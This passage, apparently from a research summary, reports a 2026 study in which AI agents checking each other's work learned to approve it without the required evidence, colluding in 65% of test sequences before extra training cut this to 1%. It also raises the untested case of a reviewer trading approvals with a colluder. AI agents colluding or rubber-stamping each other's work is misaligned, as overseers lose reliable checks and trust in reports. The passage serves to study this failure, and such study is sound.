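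Incentives can also lead reviewers to collude. *PROVE* (2026) found that agents checking each other's work learned to approve it without the required evidence when feedback rewarded approval. They colluded in this way in 65% of test sequences before extra training and in 1% after fewer than 200 training interactions, with no detectable loss in task success. The trained agents still received feedback that favoured approval, but they no longer let it decide their verdicts. The test sequences were new to the agents but came from the same environment as the training, so the result does not show that trained reviewers would resist a different inducement, such as a colluder's offer to approve their work in return.
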